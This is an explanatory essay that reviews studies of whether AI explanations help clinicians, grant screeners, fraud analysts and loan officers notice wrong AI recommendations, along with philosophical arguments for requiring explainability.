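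In their review, Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on examples are more promising than heatmaps, because they make clinicians compare cases. In one study of 16 doctors, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. Another study, of ten doctors, found better accuracy with a protocol that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The evidence for this view is still thin. The study the reviewers consider most rigorous had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and the reported advantages of example-based explanations were in measures such as trust and satisfaction.

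### Wrong advice and warning signals

Doctors increasingly get advice from general chatbots, which give a diagnosis and reasons for it in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

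Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly wrong ones scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The paper attributes it to automation bias, but the trial cannot establish this because it compared doctors who had better AI with doctors who had worse AI. Wrong recommendations can lower a score by misleading a doctor, but a doctor who recognises and ignores them also does worse than a colleague who gets the right answer from the AI.

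Suppose, to use invented figures, that doctors score 75 percent on their own and 90 percent with correct advice. A doctor who disregarded all three wrong recommendations would average 82.5 percent over the six cases, 7.5 points below a colleague with six correct ones, even without any automation bias. To measure the bias, the researchers would have needed a group without AI, or the doctors' own answers before they saw the recommendations. Jabbour and colleagues did measure accuracy without AI, so their finding that biased models mislead clinicians is better supported.

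The quality of the advice still mattered after 20 hours of training, but the trial also had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with 72 doctors who had also had AI training. They too diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw a general statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a warning signal for each case. The signal was a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy, shown with a traffic light in the matching colour. Three language models from different families assessed each recommendation, and the rating was their average.

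Doctors with these additions scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they got both the traffic light and the general statement, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The score also covers both sound and faulty recommendations, so a higher average does not by itself show how many more errors doctors rejected.

The traffic light, like a confidence score, estimates how likely the output is to be right but does not explain it. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this gives even an uninformed user something to act on. It shows the doctor which cases deserve a closer look, which the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment failed to do. But it can flag a mistake only when the other models detect it. They may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to make, because they could make the same error themselves. If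 they did, the light would be green even though the output was wrong.

### What vignettes leave out

Vignettes differ from real care in ways that could make explanations look either better or worse than they are. A hospital doctor can look for an AI's mistake by examining the patient again, ordering another test or asking a colleague, but participants in an experiment cannot. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study saw only the image, with no information about the patient.

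Experiments can also use worse equipment than clinics do. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes an experiment in which radiographers and students viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and could not go back to an earlier image until the end of the examination. In a clinic, they would have had proper screens and compared all the images before deciding. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected. People who cannot see the evidence clearly may depend more on the AI than they would at work.

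Other differences between these studies and everyday practice probably make explanations look more helpful than they would be in practice. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had no upper time limit, and the doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, while an emergency doctor may have two. Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors warn, in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, that working in a hurry, as many clinicians do, will probably make errors from automation bias worse. The FDA gives the same reason for not exempting software for urgent decisions from its device rules.

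Errors and diseases are also much more common in vignettes than in practice. Half of Chanda and colleagues' images were melanomas, whereas most of the moles a dermatologist sees are clearly harmless. Half of the recommendations Jabbour's participants saw came from biased models. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a few cases per person, but frequent errors may also keep people alert. A doctor who has accepted 200 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to read the explanation of the next one. But she has also had months to learn where the tool tends to fail, and six cases are too few to learn that.

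Researchers can imitate the screen a doctor uses more easily than the circumstances in which the doctor decides. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The patient data was laid out much like the electronic records that most of these doctors use in British hospitals. Each doctor made decisions with no advice, with information about what other doctors had done, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the features that had influenced it. This design is good for isolating the effect of the explanation. But a wrong choice could not harm a patient, and the doctors did not have to explain their doses to a colleague or a family.

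### Evidence from live care

Few studies follow clinicians who use explanations with actual patients. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies and classed only four as tests in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, an emergency department gave 45 doctors an AI's predictions of Covid-19 pneumonia from chest X-rays, with heatmaps, during routine care. The reviewers report that the doctors did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. The doctors may have ignored the AI or already agreed with it.

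Another of the four studies, on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck, found that an AI with real-time explanations significantly improved diagnosis at three centres, but this does not show what the explanations contributed. A third covered 46 clinicians at six hospitals who used AI to assess fetal ultrasound scans. They judged one type of explanation, which outlined the anatomy in the image, useful in 72.4 percent of cases. This figure reflects the clinicians' opinions, and the example of the neurosurgeons shows that users' interest in explanations may have little to do with catching errors.

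According to Ud Din and colleagues, none of the 51 studies examined whether clinicians learn over time when to rely on an AI, or whether they tire of reading its explanations. The reviewers also found almost nothing on what happens to patients afterwards. An explanation that prevented one missed cancer a year might be worthwhile even if it never changed average accuracy, but no experiment with 20 cases could detect that benefit.

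Hospitals can learn about a model's faults from live care without testing explanations. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents MedLog, a system for recording what medical AI does in use, and applies it to BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. BEACON was much better at ranking patients under 50 by their risk of respiratory failure than those aged 65 or over, scoring 0.97 for the younger group and 0.82 for the older on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor treating one 70-year-old could not have seen this difference, however good the explanation.

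The log also revealed a fault that could mislead a careful reader. BEACON used a recent laboratory test partly as a sign that staff were worried about the patient. When nobody ordered a new test, the risk score fell, and clinicians might take this to mean that the patient was recovering. A label giving the age of the last result would let a nurse notice the problem in seconds, without knowing how the model works.

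## Evidence from grant screening, fraud review and lending

People who screen grant applications, review suspicious payments or approve loans often know the work well, but they may handle dozens of cases a day, with only minutes for each. They also get poor feedback. For example, a funder rarely learns whether a project it rejected would have succeeded. Several experiments have tested the sixth premise using real proposals, payments or loans.

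### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds technology projects with a social purpose. Its staff reject about half of all applications in a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested AI help with this screening on 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. Of the 228 screeners, 72 were staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

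The screeners applied five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regard three as factual, such as whether the project has at least a prototype, and two as matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each proposal and wrote about 200 words of reasons for each criterion. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with reasons. They had two and a half minutes per proposal, which is too short for most people to read 1,000 words of reasons, let alone compare them with the proposal.

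Readers can work out from the paper's estimates how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

The reasons made a clear difference only in the last row, where they raised agreement by 11.5 points over the bare recommendation (p = 0.006). This fits the third premise, since the reasons were most persuasive where people were least able to check them. A screener can look for a prototype in the proposal but has no quick way to check a claim that the proposal isn't good enough. Experts followed these rejections about as readily as students did.

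GPT-4's reasons may also have made its rejections look more certain than they were. The researchers had it reject any proposal that it scored below 75 percent on any criterion. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals.

### Compliance without better decisions

There is no right answer about which proposals deserve to advance, so Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with the opinions of outside experts. Successive versions of the paper describe the results differently. In the 2024 version, people with bare recommendations selected better proposals than either of the other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 3,002 decisions, both AI groups did better than people without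 AI. In the newest version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The versions disagree on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI, but none of them reports that adding reasons to a recommendation improved decisions.

The newest version also separates wrongly passed proposals from wrongly rejected ones. It uses a panel of four experts as the standard, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. People who saw reasons passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the panel would have passed. They seem to have been more willing to reject proposals, rather than better at telling good ones from bad.

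At this stage, a wrong rejection does more damage than a wrong pass, because outside judges review the proposals that pass and nobody reviews the ones that fail. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal independently and discuss any disagreement. That protection would be weaker if both had read the same persuasive case for rejection.

The 2024 abstract gave a more hopeful account of people who paid close attention. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, people who engaged more were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen its reasons. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But they measured engagement by counting clicks anywhere in the screening tool, so a high count doesn't show that someone studied the reasons. A screener who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked around to find support for passing the proposal. The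 analysis also counted every override, whether or not it was correct.

In the newest version, by contrast, the researchers conclude that reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against a wrong recommendation. They attribute this to persuasive text replacing independent checking. Both findings could be true if some people override more when they look closely, but most look less closely. The later finding is more relevant to the assumption because it concerns whether people corrected GPT-4's mistakes.

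### Fraud analysts and the raw data

Being more willing to reject could be useful in other work. Okoone reports that Lane and colleagues say explanations might support suitably cautious decisions in fraud detection. But a fraud analyst who blocks a genuine payment loses the shop a sale, so she also needs to tell genuine payments from fraudulent ones.

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations were feature attributions from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of the loss.

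The comparison with raw data suggests that analysts with enough time would have made better decisions without the model. An experimenter who had compared only the two conditions with a score would have missed this and concluded that explanations help. A company with a long queue of payments might still accept slightly worse decisions to get faster ones, so the best display doesn't depend on accuracy alone.

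In a follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues brought the experiment closer to the analysts' actual work. Among other changes, they gave mistakes about large payments more weight than mistakes about small ones. They found no evidence that any of the three kinds of explanation added value. The partial benefit in the first study therefore seems to have depended on how the researchers set up the task and measured success.

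### Lending decisions

Explanations can also make bad lending advice more convincing. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which people without lending expertise made loan decisions with an AI's recommendations. They followed 62.0 percent of wrong recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5 percent when they saw which features had influenced the recommendation, and 70.9 percent when they saw the outcomes the AI predicted. Predicted outcomes are likely to repeat the recommendation's mistakes because they come from the same model, even though they sound directly relevant to a lender.

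*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which encouraging professional loan officers to evaluate AI recommendations critically made their decisions more accurate and fairer. This suggests that employers can help by asking loan officers to question the AI, but it isn't evidence that explanations help.

A loan officer may also prefer not to know how the AI reached its recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private US lender making real $10,000 loans. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 people recruited online reviewed pairs of requests from unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI gave one borrower less than a 10 percent chance of default and the other more than 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI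 and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

About 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the scores but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

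This avoidance was strongest when participants expected the explanation to show whether the AI had used race or gender. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced those details with arbitrary ones. In the plan he registered before the experiment (Chan, 2025), the substitute was whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. The effort of reading had little to do with the avoidance. People seem to have avoided explanations that could make the profitable choice feel wrong, a motive that earlier experiments on effort and stakes did not test.

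Explanations did change lending decisions. Participants were 7.4 points more likely to fund both borrowers when an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk. But they had not necessarily caught a mistake, since Chan describes the recommendation they overrode as the profit-maximising one. The explanation gave them a moral reason to object to how the AI had judged the borrower, but it did not show that the borrower would repay.

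In Chan's second experiment, which removed the moral conflict, participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid. Suppose the AI rates a borrower as high risk, and an explanation would reveal whether a two-year employment gap caused the rating. If the participant then learns privately that the borrower spent those years earning a professional certificate, the explanation becomes more valuable, because the participant has good grounds to discount the rating if the gap caused it.

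This is close to an ideal case for the assumption, since the person has relevant private information that the AI lacks and the explanation shows where to apply it. Chan reports that explanations could improve accuracy in such cases. But the amount participants were willing to pay for an explanation fell by 25.6 percent after they received the private information. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when a short tutorial took them through the reasoning. People may therefore turn down explanations when they have the knowledge to use them.

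The participants were not professional loan officers, and the bonuses were tiny. Bank employees have supervisors and legal duties that might make them look at the explanations, but they may also have much more to gain than the participants did from approving profitable loans without asking questions.

### Correcting unfair recommendations

Many people hope that explanations will help staff notice and correct discrimination. Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin and her colleagues tested this with an AI that predicted from online biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and others saw ones that highlighted words related to gender, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*.

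Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, and people who saw either kind of explanation were no more accurate than those who saw none. De-Arteaga says the decisions did not become fairer either.

Fok and Weld pointed out that an answer can be right even when the reason for it is bad. If the AI predicts that a woman is a teacher and highlights the word "she" as its reason, she may still be a teacher, and overriding the prediction would then introduce a mistake.

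Explanations that highlighted relevant words created the opposite problem. Participants often assumed the AI was free of gender bias and overrode it less, even though it could still have been biased. A model can discriminate without using gender directly. In the loan task in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), an applicant's university could stand in for gender, and an explanation that cited the university might look reasonable to someone who didn't know about this link. The researchers therefore also tested the effect of telling participants that models can be biased in this way.

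### Whether proven accuracy is enough

If explanations don't help staff catch errors, an organisation might do better to choose the most accurate AI and stop requiring explanations. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes several philosophers who defend similar views. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can justifiably trust a system that reliably gives right results, even if nobody can explain them. Their standard of reliability includes expert knowledge as well as test scores, so a system that inferred criminality from faces would fail even with high test scores.

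London points out that doctors have long used effective treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital chose a less accurate AI because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed. Krishnan adds that an organisation can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without looking inside the model.

Buijsman replies that accuracy isn't enough even if only outcomes matter, because a person usually decides what to do with the AI's output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 86 percent accuracy. People scored 55.5 percent without it and 53.9 percent with it, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters made worse decisions with an 85 percent accurate AI than with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they put in less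 effort with the better one.

These studies show that organisations should test the decisions people make with an AI as well as the AI itself, but not that explanations would improve those decisions. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have produced little or no improvement. He argues that these methods don't really explain the system, since people who use them are no better at predicting its outputs. If he is right, the benefits of a real explanation remain largely untested. Some of his best evidence comes from tasks such as the mazes, where the explanation made the answer easy to check.

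The accuracy view has its own difficulty in lending and grant screening, because an organisation sees only some of the outcomes. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. If its model is wrong about a group that it almost always refuses, the bank may never discover the mistake from its records. To prove the model accurate, it would then need other evidence, such as the results of lending to a random sample of applicants the model would refuse.

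### Reasons that don't depend on catching errors

Buijsman's outcome argument has two parts. The first is the assumption itself, that explanations help staff decide when to follow an AI. The second is that explanations help people correct decisions afterwards, when someone complains or investigates. That could be true even if the loan officer never catches an error herself.

A refused borrower may know things that neither the loan officer nor the model does. If the bank tells her that a two-year employment gap counted against her, she can reply that she was studying for a certificate, even if she doesn't know how to assess credit risk. Buijsman notes that access to the data would let her correct a wrong date or a missing payment, but that she needs the reasoning to object to how the bank interpreted a true fact. This is the best justification for the legal right to an explanation. The right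 only helps her if the explanation accurately reflects how the decision was made and someone at the bank will reconsider the case. A fluent but misleading explanation could persuade her not to complain.

Assigning responsibility is harder. An investigator can examine a written reason and may learn from it whether the officer ignored an obvious problem. But if experiments show that officers with explanations rarely catch the model's errors, the bank can't fairly blame an officer for missing one just because an explanation was on her screen. More of the responsibility should then fall on the people who chose the model, set its threshold and decided how much time the officer would have. Records of those choices may matter more than an explanation of each loan.

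An auditor can also use explanations to look for faults across many loans, such as undue weight on postcode, as a hospital can with patient records. Chan's results suggest the bank should give this job to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the loans, since people who profit from a recommendation may prefer not to look.

Krishnan argues that auditors can often find faults without explanations. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the similar shape and colour made the cause easy to guess. Explanations would be more useful for subtle mistakes, but Buijsman concedes that hopes of using them for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Researchers can sometimes change the internal parts of a model that produce a behaviour, though the change may also have unintended effects.

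Some reasons for explaining AI decisions don't depend on whether explanations improve outcomes. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to speak up for their own interests, which requires enough information to plan how to meet an institution's rules and to object when it treats them unfairly. Lazar argues that people who use AI to exercise power over others owe them reasons, even when the results are good. Experiments in which explanations failed to help people detect errors don't weaken these arguments. But the arguments don't settle how much explanation people are owed, since a bank could provide part of it by publishing the system's purpose, error rates and known biases. That information would help a borrower object to the system as a whole, but not to the bank's decision about her.

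Buijsman doesn't conclude that organisations must stop using AI they can't explain, and he accepts that the outcome argument gives no reason to reject such a system if it leads to better decisions. He thinks the important thing is that a person can explain the final decision. He therefore advises against having staff merely approve an AI's recommendations, and prefers that AI support their work without replacing their judgment. For instance, an AI might point out a missing document in a loan file, while the officer assesses the applicant and gives her own reasons. She would then understand the decision she was defending, but she would also have to do most of the work the bank may have bought the AI to avoid.
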